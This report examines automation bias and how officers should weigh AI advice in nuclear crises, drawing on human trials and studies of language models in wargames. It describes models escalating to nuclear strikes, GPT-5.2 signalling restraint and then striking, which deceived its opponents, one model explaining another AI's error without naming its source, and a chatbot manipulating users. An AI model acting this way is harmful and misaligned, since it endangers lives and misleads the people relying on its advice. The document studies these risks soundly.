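Sixty-eight percent of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. The result also depends on a single test case. No group received the same warning from a human analyst, so the experiment cannot rule out that people would have followed a person just as readily. If so, it measured deference to advisers in general, not automation bias. Burga acknowledges these limits and thinks the effect in a real crisis could be weaker, because of the higher stakes, or stronger, because of stress and years of correct advice.

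### Does a shown failure teach judgement or distrust?

The group that had seen the AI fail struck about as rarely as the group without AI. Burga concludes that simulated failures during training could protect operators against automation bias. This result is promising because such training would be cheap.

However, the final crisis contained another false alarm, so a participant who had stopped listening to the AI would have done as well as one who weighed its warning carefully. To tell them apart, Burga would have also needed a case in which the AI correctly spotted a danger that most people missed. The experiment shows that a failure can reduce automation bias, but not that it produces appropriate reliance.

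The earlier failure was also recent and very similar to the final one, since both were exaggerated warnings. Experiencing it might not prepare an officer for an AI that misses a real attack, and its effect might not last a year. Much of the distrust was justified, because one failure in four is a poor record. If trainers stage a failure of a system that errs once in a thousand cases, they need to tell trainees the real error rate, or trainees may reject too much good advice.

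Burga also gave the survey to two large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the final crisis, GPT-3.5 never chose to strike without the AI assessment, but did so in nine of ten runs with it. GPT-4 never chose to strike without the assessment and did so in four of ten runs with it. In five of GPT-3.5's nine strikes, its explanation did not mention the AI assessment and instead described the indicators as alarming. Both models are old and ten runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that a model reviewing another's work may repeat its errors and explain them in a way that hides their source.

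### A crisis exercise in three rounds

The European Leadership Network, a group of former and serving European leaders, tried a more realistic setting with people who knew more about the subject. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report on a workshop for strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Groups worked through the same computer-simulated crisis three times:

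- In the first round they had intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussion.
- The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption.
- The third round kept these and added AI warnings about points where bias might affect the decision. The warnings did not recommend any action.

Participants noticed that groups welcomed the AI's output when it agreed with them. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. When it disagreed, groups were more likely to set it aside than to explore why, and few described asking what assumptions it made. Some participants also worried that a confident estimate that war was unlikely could tempt leaders to take more risks.

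Selective trust in an AI has much the same effect as reporting only the alarming signs, as the KGB's offices did for RYAN. Suppose an AI makes four separate assessments. Two point to an attack, with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, and two point against it, with a ratio of 1/3 each. Together they cancel out, but a group that accepts only the first two multiplies its estimated odds of an attack by nine.

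These observations seem to conflict with Burga's result, in which many people followed an AI that contradicted the indicators. But Burga's participants were mostly non-experts who had just watched the AI succeed four times, whereas the workshop participants already had firm views about nuclear strategy. Pogrebna and Paul suggest that people who are unsure of themselves may rely on the AI even when it challenges them, which would explain both results.

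The workshop is good evidence that informed people recognise these habits, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are. Its findings are mostly participants' reflections, including guesses about what real leaders would do, rather than counts of decisions. Every group also played the rounds in the same order. By the third round they had already seen the crisis twice, so even a clear improvement could have come from practice rather than the AI's warnings.

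### AI models as national leaders

Other researchers have used language models in place of human players. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations, and Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies. Most of Rivera's models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth's game had no nuclear options, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, cites a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

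The models in those studies are now out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer ones: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. They played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

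Press reports confused several of the results. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, for example, cited "strategic nuclear threats" in 76% of games as evidence that models had dropped bombs. It also attributed Gemini's figure for tactical strikes to GPT-5.2. The table shows what each term meant in the game and how often each action occurred.

| Level | What a side did | Games where either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
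|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | Said it was considering nuclear weapons, moved them forward, tested one or threatened enemy forces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | Fired a nuclear weapon at a military target | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | Threatened to destroy cities | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war | Attacked the capital and other cities | Three occurrences | 0% | 7% | 14% |

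In the paper, both sides signalled in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the tactical level in 95%. The shared figure may explain some of the confusion. King's College London's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, uses 95% for tactical strikes.

The paper may count a side as having used nuclear weapons when it only threatened to. Its "tactical use" category covers anything at or above the level of a limited strike on a military target, and the game ranks a threat to destroy cities above that strike. Payne mentions three occasions when such a threat came without a limited strike. Even if these were in three different games and no strike followed in any of them, 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, would still have included a nuclear strike.

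The rates also include accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and criticizes the charts for mixing them with the models' own choices. The criticism matters most for all-out war. Both times GPT-5.2 reached it, the model had chosen a less severe action and the game had raised it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once. Accidents affected about 7% of all choices, so they can't explain most of the escalation, but a single accident can change how a whole game is counted.

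### What deadlines changed

In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the tactical level | 17% of games | 100% of games |
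| Typical highest action | Moving nuclear weapons forward | Threatening cities or giving a final warning |

On the last turn of a game it was losing, GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Its earlier restraint had misled its opponents. Gemini twice noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out, predicted that it would hold back again, and lost to a nuclear attack on that turn. A tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have made the same mistake and considered GPT-5.2 cautious. Claude's highest level of escalation was typically a threat against cities, with or without a deadline.

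Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not have been the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the enemy planned to overthrow the government and that "all options must be considered". A model that acted on its briefing would have escalated in those games even without a deadline.

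Even so, the result matters for anyone who asks a model for advice in a hurry. An officer who tells a model that the president has six minutes left may be supplying a necessary fact, but may also be making a more aggressive answer more likely.

### Did the models or the rules cause the escalation?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' tendency to escalate to the text they learn from. Published work on nuclear strategy is largely about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts seldom reach the training data. This is a plausible reason for a general tendency to escalate, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it faced a deadline even though it had learned from the same text.

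The rules of the game probably contributed too. Under Payne's scoring, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory at the other's expense, and a large enough lead won the game. His most quoted finding besides nuclear use is that no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, but under these rules a player that never concedes may just be playing to win. Real leaders can make concessions that leave both countries better off, such as a compromise that avoids a war.

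In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report a different result. The two analysts, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by AI models. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of picking from a menu. The first version ended without war, although the models carried out some nuclear demonstrations. The second version gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons and also ended peacefully. The models used nuclear weapons only when the analysts ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

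League and Dawson do not claim to know why their results differed from Payne's, because they ran each version only a few times and the games differed in more than one way. They propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one model, changing the goals and the format of the moves separately. That would be a better test than more runs of an unchanged game, which would only measure the same behaviour more precisely.

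In their simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models were apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. A model asked about a new nuclear crisis might likewise repeat what happened in the Cold War.

### When models give advice instead

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he pointed out that AI models already advise human strategists. A model that plays a leader tries to win and its choice takes effect at once, whereas a person can question an adviser's recommendation, combine it with other evidence or ignore it.

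The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues comes closer to this second task. They gave eight models 76 short scenarios about escalation and asked each model which of five actions a state should take. They varied the state and some of the wording, and asked every version five times. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of answers recommended a nuclear threat, but under 2% recommended using nuclear weapons.

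This result does not necessarily contradict Payne's 95%, because the benchmark counts single answers and Payne counts whole games. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices in each. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). A 9% chance per choice would be enough to produce 95%. This comparison is rough because choices within a game are not independent, but it shows how a small rate per answer can add up in a long crisis. A staff that consults a model every few minutes for several days will probably see some of its rarer recommendations.

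The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asks once cannot know whether another run would have given different advice. Asking several times reveals this instability, but agreement between runs is weak evidence that the advice is good. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of cases.

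Answers also depended on the country. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But an analyst who asks a model to simulate North Korea's leaders should check whether its answer is based on known doctrine or only on the leaders' reputation.

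The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether any of these rates is too high. Its five options also leave out much of what a good adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

### One model, very different advice

The language of the conversation can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made nine models strategic advisers to a fictional country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. The prompt described a board game and a leadership that expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

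In a version where the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. The facts of the scenario were the same each time. Language made little difference for most of the other models, and several launched in nearly every run.

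GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the settings with the same model.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a long crisis | Tactical level or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country that will lose if it is behind when time runs out | Tactical level or higher in 100% of games |
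| Touchent | Help a country win a game in which a nuclear launch guarantees victory | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

GPT-5.2 seems very reluctant to use nuclear weapons in the last study but very willing in Touchent's. The highest rates come from games in which the model had to win, which fits League and Dawson's suggestion that goals matter a great deal, although the studies differ in other ways too. A model's general reputation for caution or aggression is therefore a poor guide to the advice it will give on a particular question. Officers would need results from tests of the system they use, as configured, on questions like the ones they will ask in a crisis.

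### What a recommendation to strike assumes

The AI in Burga's final crisis gave a 67% chance of attack and advised striking first. The advice does not follow from the number alone, because it also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let W be the harm of striking when no attack was coming, and H the extra harm of waiting when one was. Striking first has the lower expected harm only if:

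**probability of attack > W ÷ (W + H)**

| How bad a mistaken strike is, compared with waiting during a real attack | Probability needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 67% |
| Ten times as bad | 91% |
| A hundred times as bad | 99% |

If an AI recommends a strike when the probability of a real attack is 67%, its recommendation implies that starting a nuclear war by mistake is at most about twice as bad as waiting during a real attack. A president who thinks it is ten times as bad should reject the recommendation, even if the 67% is correct. The formula also leaves out other choices, such as waiting a few minutes for radar data, which may be better than striking now or not striking at all.

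Advisers can have different thresholds. In Burga's data, GPT-3.5 began to favour a strike when it put the chance of attack at about 54%, compared with about 61% for people and for GPT-4. If both models put the chance at 57%, GPT-3.5 would tend to recommend a strike and GPT-4 would not. An officer who saw only the recommendations would probably think the models disagreed about how likely North Korea was to attack.

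The wording of a prompt can make a model more likely to recommend nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some scenarios, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, another Chinese model, while the other five models showed no significant change. If survival really is at stake, the model should take that into account, because waiting is then more dangerous. But frightened staff may write such a sentence about any serious crisis. The model's recommendation then partly reflects their fear, and a commander who has not seen the prompt may mistake it for an independent judgement that the danger is grave.

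## How to weigh AI advice, step by step

Asking to see the prompt behind a recommendation is one useful check. A commander needs several more, because the errors in the cases from 1960 to 2026 came from different sources.

### Where the errors arose

| Case | Source of the error | What people did | What exposed the error, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, 1960 | The radar picked up the Moon | Rejected the alarm | The missing impact points |
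| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds looked like launches | Rejected the alarm | The small number of missiles, then the empty radar screens |
| NORAD, 1979 | Exercise data reached the live screens | Rejected the alarm | Data straight from the sensors |
| NORAD, 1980 | A failing chip changed digits in a message | Started bomber engines, then rejected the alarm | Data straight from the sensors |
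| Israel, 1973 | Analysts explained away signs of war | Called up the reserves too late | A list, made in advance, of signs that would raise the estimate |
| RYAN, 1980s | KGB offices reported mainly alarming signs | Demanded more such reports | A count of the signs that did not appear |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Crew members misread or misreported correct data | Shot down an airliner | The altitude on the consoles |
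| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Very broad criteria made a jet look like a missile | Shot down the jet | A call to headquarters, or more time |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Prepared to board, then stopped | The documents behind the claim |
| Minab school, 2026 | A database entry was years out of date | Struck the school | The date of the newest evidence |

Officers rejected all four false missile alarms, and each time they had something to compare the alarm with. In the cases that ended in deaths, a useful comparison was usually possible too, but nobody made it in time.

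However, the sample includes no case in which officers dismissed a machine's correct warning of an attack. The closest is 1973, when people dismissed real signs of war in human intelligence reports. Anyone who learned only from the false alarms might conclude that they should doubt everything, so a sound procedure must also allow for raising an estimate.

### Eight steps

1. Before reading the advice, write down how likely the event is, as a range, with the main reason.
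2. Split the advice into what it detects, what it concludes about intentions and what it recommends. Judge each part separately.
3. Find the document, image or sensor reading behind each claim, and its date.
4. Ask whether anyone has tested the system, together with its users, on a situation like this one.
5. Add political and military context, but only what neither the system nor the first estimate has already counted.
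6. Look for evidence that shares neither the system's data nor its way of failing.
7. Before that evidence arrives, write down which result would raise the estimate, which would lower it, and by how much.
8. Choose an action that suits the remaining doubt, and prefer one that is easy to reverse.

The order matters most for steps 1 and 7. An estimate that officers or analysts write after reading the advice is no longer a separate opinion, and a test they choose after seeing its result is easy to explain away.

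### A 90% warning, worked through

Suppose an AI system watches for missile attacks on an air base. It learned from equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, and it reports a 90% chance of attack. The numbers here are invented.

At the start of the shift, the duty officer took into account the neighbouring country's exercise and put the chance of an attack at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

The officer first needs to turn the 90% into a likelihood ratio:

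**likelihood ratio = odds the AI reports ÷ odds of an attack in its training data**

Half of the training cases were attacks, so those odds were 1 to 1. The AI reports odds of 9 to 1, so the ratio is 9. The officer multiplies 1/99 by 9 and gets odds of 1/11, a probability of about 8%.

This works only if the AI's percentages are accurate on balanced data, meaning that about nine in ten of the test cases it scored at 90% really were attacks. It also matters what the data contained. The same "90%" can mean very different things:

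| Share of attacks in the training data | Likelihood ratio of a 90% report | Probability of attack, with a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 8% |
| 20% | 36 | 27% |
| 1% | 891 | 90% |

In the last row, the AI's 90% already accounts for how rare attacks are. An officer who did not know this and used a ratio of 9 would wrongly lower the estimate to 8%.

Suppose a second model analyzes the same feed and also reports an attack. If it would do so in 95% of real attacks and in 90% of the first model's false alarms, its likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06. This raises the probability of an attack only from 8.3% to 8.8%, so the officer can ignore the second report.

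The base also has a radar that does not supply the feed. Before looking at it, the officer writes down what each result would mean. A radar contact has a ratio of 20 and would raise the probability to about 65%. No contact has a ratio of 0.05 and would lower it to about 0.5%, provided the radar is working and any missiles should be in view by now.

The officer then has to choose an action, and the threshold formula from the simulated crises works for any action, not only a first strike. If being caught in the open is 99 times as bad as a needless trip to the shelters, the threshold for sheltering is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or a 1% probability of attack. If firing back at a country that has not attacked is 99 times as bad as delaying a justified response, the threshold for firing is 99%. At 8%, the officer should send people to the shelters. If the radar then shows a contact, the probability rises to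 65%, so people should stay in the shelters, but that is still far too low to fire. If the radar shows nothing, people can come out.

### If the prior is only a guess

The officer's 1% is a guess, and the arithmetic can make it look like a measurement. To guard against this, the officer can repeat the calculation with other guesses and see whether the decision changes.

| Officer's prior | After the AI's report | If the radar also shows a contact | If the radar is silent |
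|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 15% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 8% | 65% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 95% | 4.8% |

These three officers' priors differ by up to a factor of 100, but none of the officers would reach the 99% needed to fire, and all would send people to the shelters after a radar contact. They disagree about sheltering only when the radar shows nothing or its result has not yet arrived, and a needless hour in a shelter does little harm. When a decision depends on the prior, the staff should tell the commander so instead of reporting a single number.

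The likelihood ratios can be guesses too. Testers can measure the AI's ratio more easily than anyone can measure the chance of war, but only for situations that resemble their tests.

### Does it help to decide first?

Trials only partly support writing down an estimate before seeing the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could tell whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 86 participants saw the AI's answer from the start in some rounds, while in others they decided first and saw it only if it differed from theirs.

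People kept a correct first answer 84% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and a wrong first answer 41% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods.

| Errors per 100 decisions | AI's answer shown from the start | Person decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Ended with the same wrong answer as the AI | 2.1 | 2.8 |

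The researchers conclude from their three experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject correct advice more often. In this experiment, the final answers show the opposite pattern, because about two thirds of the 2.8 errors came from rounds in which the person and the AI had separately made the same mistake. In those rounds, the AI's answer never appeared, and nothing prompted the person to look again. An officer who agrees with the AI should therefore still go through the remaining steps.

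Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether 70 American doctors did better when they saw an AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterward. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher than the other group.

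The transcripts also suggested that the AI leaned towards the doctor's answer when it had seen one, even though it had been told to analyse the case independently. An officer should therefore keep the written estimate out of the prompt, because the AI may otherwise agree with it only because it has seen it.

Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found, in an analysis of only 27 people, that those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to a different answer from the AI, even after accounting for whether the AI was right. A range such as "0.5% to 3%" is probably easier to revise than a verdict.

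The stronger argument for the first step is that it leaves a record. Without one, the officer has no prior to update with the AI's advice, and nobody can check later whether the same fact was counted twice.

### Prompts, alternatives and checklists

Doctors and pilots use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that make them name an alternative before accepting the obvious answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they have to consider why it might be wrong. People often found the most effective designs the most frustrating, so tired staff may try to get around them.

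In a longer conversation with an AI, a short warning may work better than a more demanding check. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people used a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices, for example towards a hotel that was worse and more expensive. Without a warning, people went along with it 72% of the time. A short warning at the right moment cut this to 54%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The groups were small, so the study does not show that writing a response does harm, but it gives no reason to require one for every alert.

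Who thinks of the alternatives may also matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the AI listed several possible diagnoses. They did best when it set out its reasoning step by step. Perhaps the list made the AI look thorough. An officer should name at least one innocent explanation without the AI's help.

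Jovchevski and colleagues propose building such friction into the software, with tools that make users reflect on their reasons or show them contrary evidence. Tools that show contrary evidence seem more promising for warning crews, because being told "the radar shows nothing" is more useful than being asked "are you sure?". A checklist can also mislead, as the automated one did in the 1992 flight simulator experiment.

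A chess experiment gives some support for separating the detection from the recommendation. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes how AI either told players what to do or only signalled that a position needed attention. Players given a specific move improved more at that moment, but made more mistakes on later moves without the AI. The attention signal helped less at first, but players who received it also played better afterwards. For a warning crew, this favours showing "possible launch, check the radar" before any recommended response, especially if the crew might lose the AI during an attack.

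### Making the evidence easy to check

People defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) draw on 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants and likewise favour independent verification over explanations alone.

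A link that opens the ship's manifest will therefore probably help more than a paragraph about why the AI is confident. The date of the newest image should appear next to the target's label, so an officer can see it without searching. Directive 203 already calls for analysts to describe their sources, but a reader with three minutes also needs to be able to open those sources.

### Has anyone tested it with people?

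An AI can do well in tests and still make its users perform worse. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged how urgently intensive-care patients needed help. They did 53–67% better than when working alone if the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse if the predictions were most misleading. With misleading predictions, they misjudged even routine cases that nurses handled easily without AI.

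The researchers recommend testing people and AI together, and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails. An average would hide the cases an officer most needs to know about. "It has been extensively tested" is therefore a poor answer to step 4, although the West Point cadets gave weight to this claim. A good answer describes the situations tested and how often users caught the AI's errors.

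A short run of correct advice is not enough reason to trust an AI either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They saw ten correct suggestions about mammograms, supposedly from an AI, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

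Showing users how accurate a system is can help them weigh its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, which averaged ratings from three AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The test favoured the traffic light because the researchers had planted the errors in one model's advice, so the other models were unlikely to repeat them. If a false report of an attack entered a feed that all the models used, they might all rate it green.

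### What training can do

Twenty hours of AI training did not prevent automation bias among doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed the training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half then received AI advice with errors planted in three of six cases. They scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the bias.

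Many governments have nevertheless endorsed a duty to train. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". This training is meant to help them make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Because the duty extends to people who approve the use of AI, a course for console operators alone would not meet it.

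The quoted provision does not mention algorithm aversion, so an armed force could satisfy it with a course that only taught people to distrust AI. Exercises should include cases where the AI is right and the trainee's first answer is wrong, as well as the staged failures that seemed to help in the simulated Korean crises.

Training also goes out of date. In their 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of an organisation's rules as the technology changes. They describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 because drivers were misusing its driver-assistance software. Tesla responded with a software update and written notes that drivers could ignore, but no training. A warning crew should not learn about a new version of its AI only from notes like these.

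### When the machine is better than its users

A procedure that encourages people to question AI could make their decisions worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, AI helped doctors, but they still did worse than the AI alone. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 57.5% of answers from doctors with AI, compared with 37.2% from doctors without it and 77.1% from the AI alone.

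Sometimes the best rule is not to override the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" but watch closely, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

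The eight steps allow for this, because the AI's likelihood ratio should reflect its accuracy. If tests showed that its warnings had a ratio of 10,000, a warning would raise a prior of 1% to 99%. An officer's vague doubt, worth a ratio of one half, would lower that only to 98%. But such a ratio is hard to prove. A navy can collect data on catapult launches every day, but surprise attacks are rare, and an opponent may plan one to look unlike anything in the tests.

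### What to settle beforehand

In Blair's timetable, the American warning teams have about three minutes, which is too little time to trace a database entry and debate a prior. But most of the procedure does not depend on the particular alarm, so staff can do it days or months earlier.

| | Beforehand | In the minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Updates the prior every shift. Records the age of the evidence and which sources share data | Opens the source. Reports the detection and the assessment separately, and says which parts AI wrote |
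| Officer | Practises with right and wrong advice. Learns what each result from a second source would mean | Checks the independent source, reads the probability from a prepared table and picks an action from an agreed list |
| Institution | Tests people and AI together. Measures likelihood ratios, sets a threshold for each action and pays for a separate sensor line | Keeps the line open and has someone on call who has not seen the AI's answer |

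The table of priors for the air base could be one such table. During an alarm, the officer would only have to look at the radar and find the right cell. If even that takes too long, the safest course is usually a reversible precaution, such as sending people to shelters. A force that leaves no time to check a second source has in effect decided in advance to trust the first one, and its senior commanders should take responsibility for that decision.

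The division of work also affects whether anyone challenges the AI. Junior staff are more likely to agree with wrong AI output, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. They may also have more to lose by disagreeing. An analyst who wrongly follows the AI can blame the system, but one who wrongly rejects it has no such excuse. Being right may not protect them either, since the Israeli officer who correctly warned of a Syrian attack in 1973 was still reprimanded.

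Institutions can reduce this risk by requiring every important assessment, including those the analyst accepts, to include a short note giving the main reason to doubt it. Expressing doubt then becomes routine instead of a challenge to a superior. The note should go up the chain with the assessment, so that a supervisor cannot quietly remove it. Reviewers should judge the note by what the analyst knew at the time, because an attack given a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten.

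## The effect on miscalculation in a nuclear crisis

By weighing AI advice carefully, officers and analysts can correct false beliefs on their own side. But the danger in a nuclear crisis can also come from the opponent's false beliefs, or from real fighting that began by mistake. How much careful weighing lowers the risk of war therefore depends on what caused the miscalculation.

### Four routes to miscalculation

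| What happens | Where careful weighing can stop it | Where it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A false warning leads to a launch | Before leaders believe the alarm, if a separate sensor can report in time | When leaders have no second sensor or no time to consult it |
| One side misreads an exercise or alert, and both sides raise their alerts in turn | When a country's own staff interpret the opponent's alert | When the opponent interprets theirs |
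| False intelligence starts a conventional clash between nuclear powers | Before the first shot | After it, when the opponent really has come under attack |
| Leaders dismiss a real warning and press on | When somebody has tested the source and can vouch for it | When no sensor or analyst noticed the danger |

A false warning of attack is the easiest kind of error to catch, because officers can check it against other sensors within minutes, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

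Counter-alerts are harder, because each side treats the other's precautions as evidence of its intentions. To use an invented figure, suppose a military staff puts the chance that its opponent is planning an attack at 1%, and then an AI system correctly reports that the opponent has raised its nuclear alert.

- If the staff's own forces have done nothing unusual, an opponent planning an attack would raise its alert 80% of the time, and a peaceful one 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 16, and the probability of an attack rises to 14%.
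- If the staff's own bombers have just dispersed, a peaceful opponent might respond with an alert 60% of the time. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.3, and the probability rises only to 1.3%.

An AI system that monitors only the opponent's forces cannot distinguish between these two situations. Before counting an alert as evidence, the staff should ask what their own side and its allies did in the preceding hours. They can also decline to match the alert, as Perroots did during Able Archer 83, but they cannot control how the opponent weighs the evidence.

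Rhombus Power, an American defence contractor, told Politico that it had used its AI to calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, although it could have looked like it. The New Republic repeats the claim and reports that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions the company's system made in 2023 (78%) were correct. This figure reveals little about the system's accuracy on nuclear alerts. Most of the predictions may have concerned easier questions, and a system that predicted "no nuclear escalation" every day would be right much more than 78% of the time.

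False intelligence can be dangerous even when it isn't about nuclear forces. Lin thinks a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin with a nuclear attack. Checking the report on the Chinese ship stopped the boarding in time. If people had died in a boarding, China would have correctly believed that Americans had attacked its ship, even if the chatbot's mistake had been found afterwards.

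Lin also imagines an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide an opponent's conventional weapons. If the same satellites serve the opponent's nuclear forces, the opponent could conclude that those forces are the next target. Losing the satellites would also deprive the opponent of some of the evidence that could correct this mistake.

Dismissing a real warning can lead to escalation too. Suppose AI correctly reports that an opponent is moving nuclear warheads to its launchers because its army is losing. Leaders who dismiss the report may continue their offensive because they wrongly believe the opponent will back down. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon until 2024, calls this kind of distrust a "trust gap". Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and then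 too little, until experience brings their trust into line with its performance. While they distrust AI, officers might also ignore a system that correctly identifies an alarm as false.

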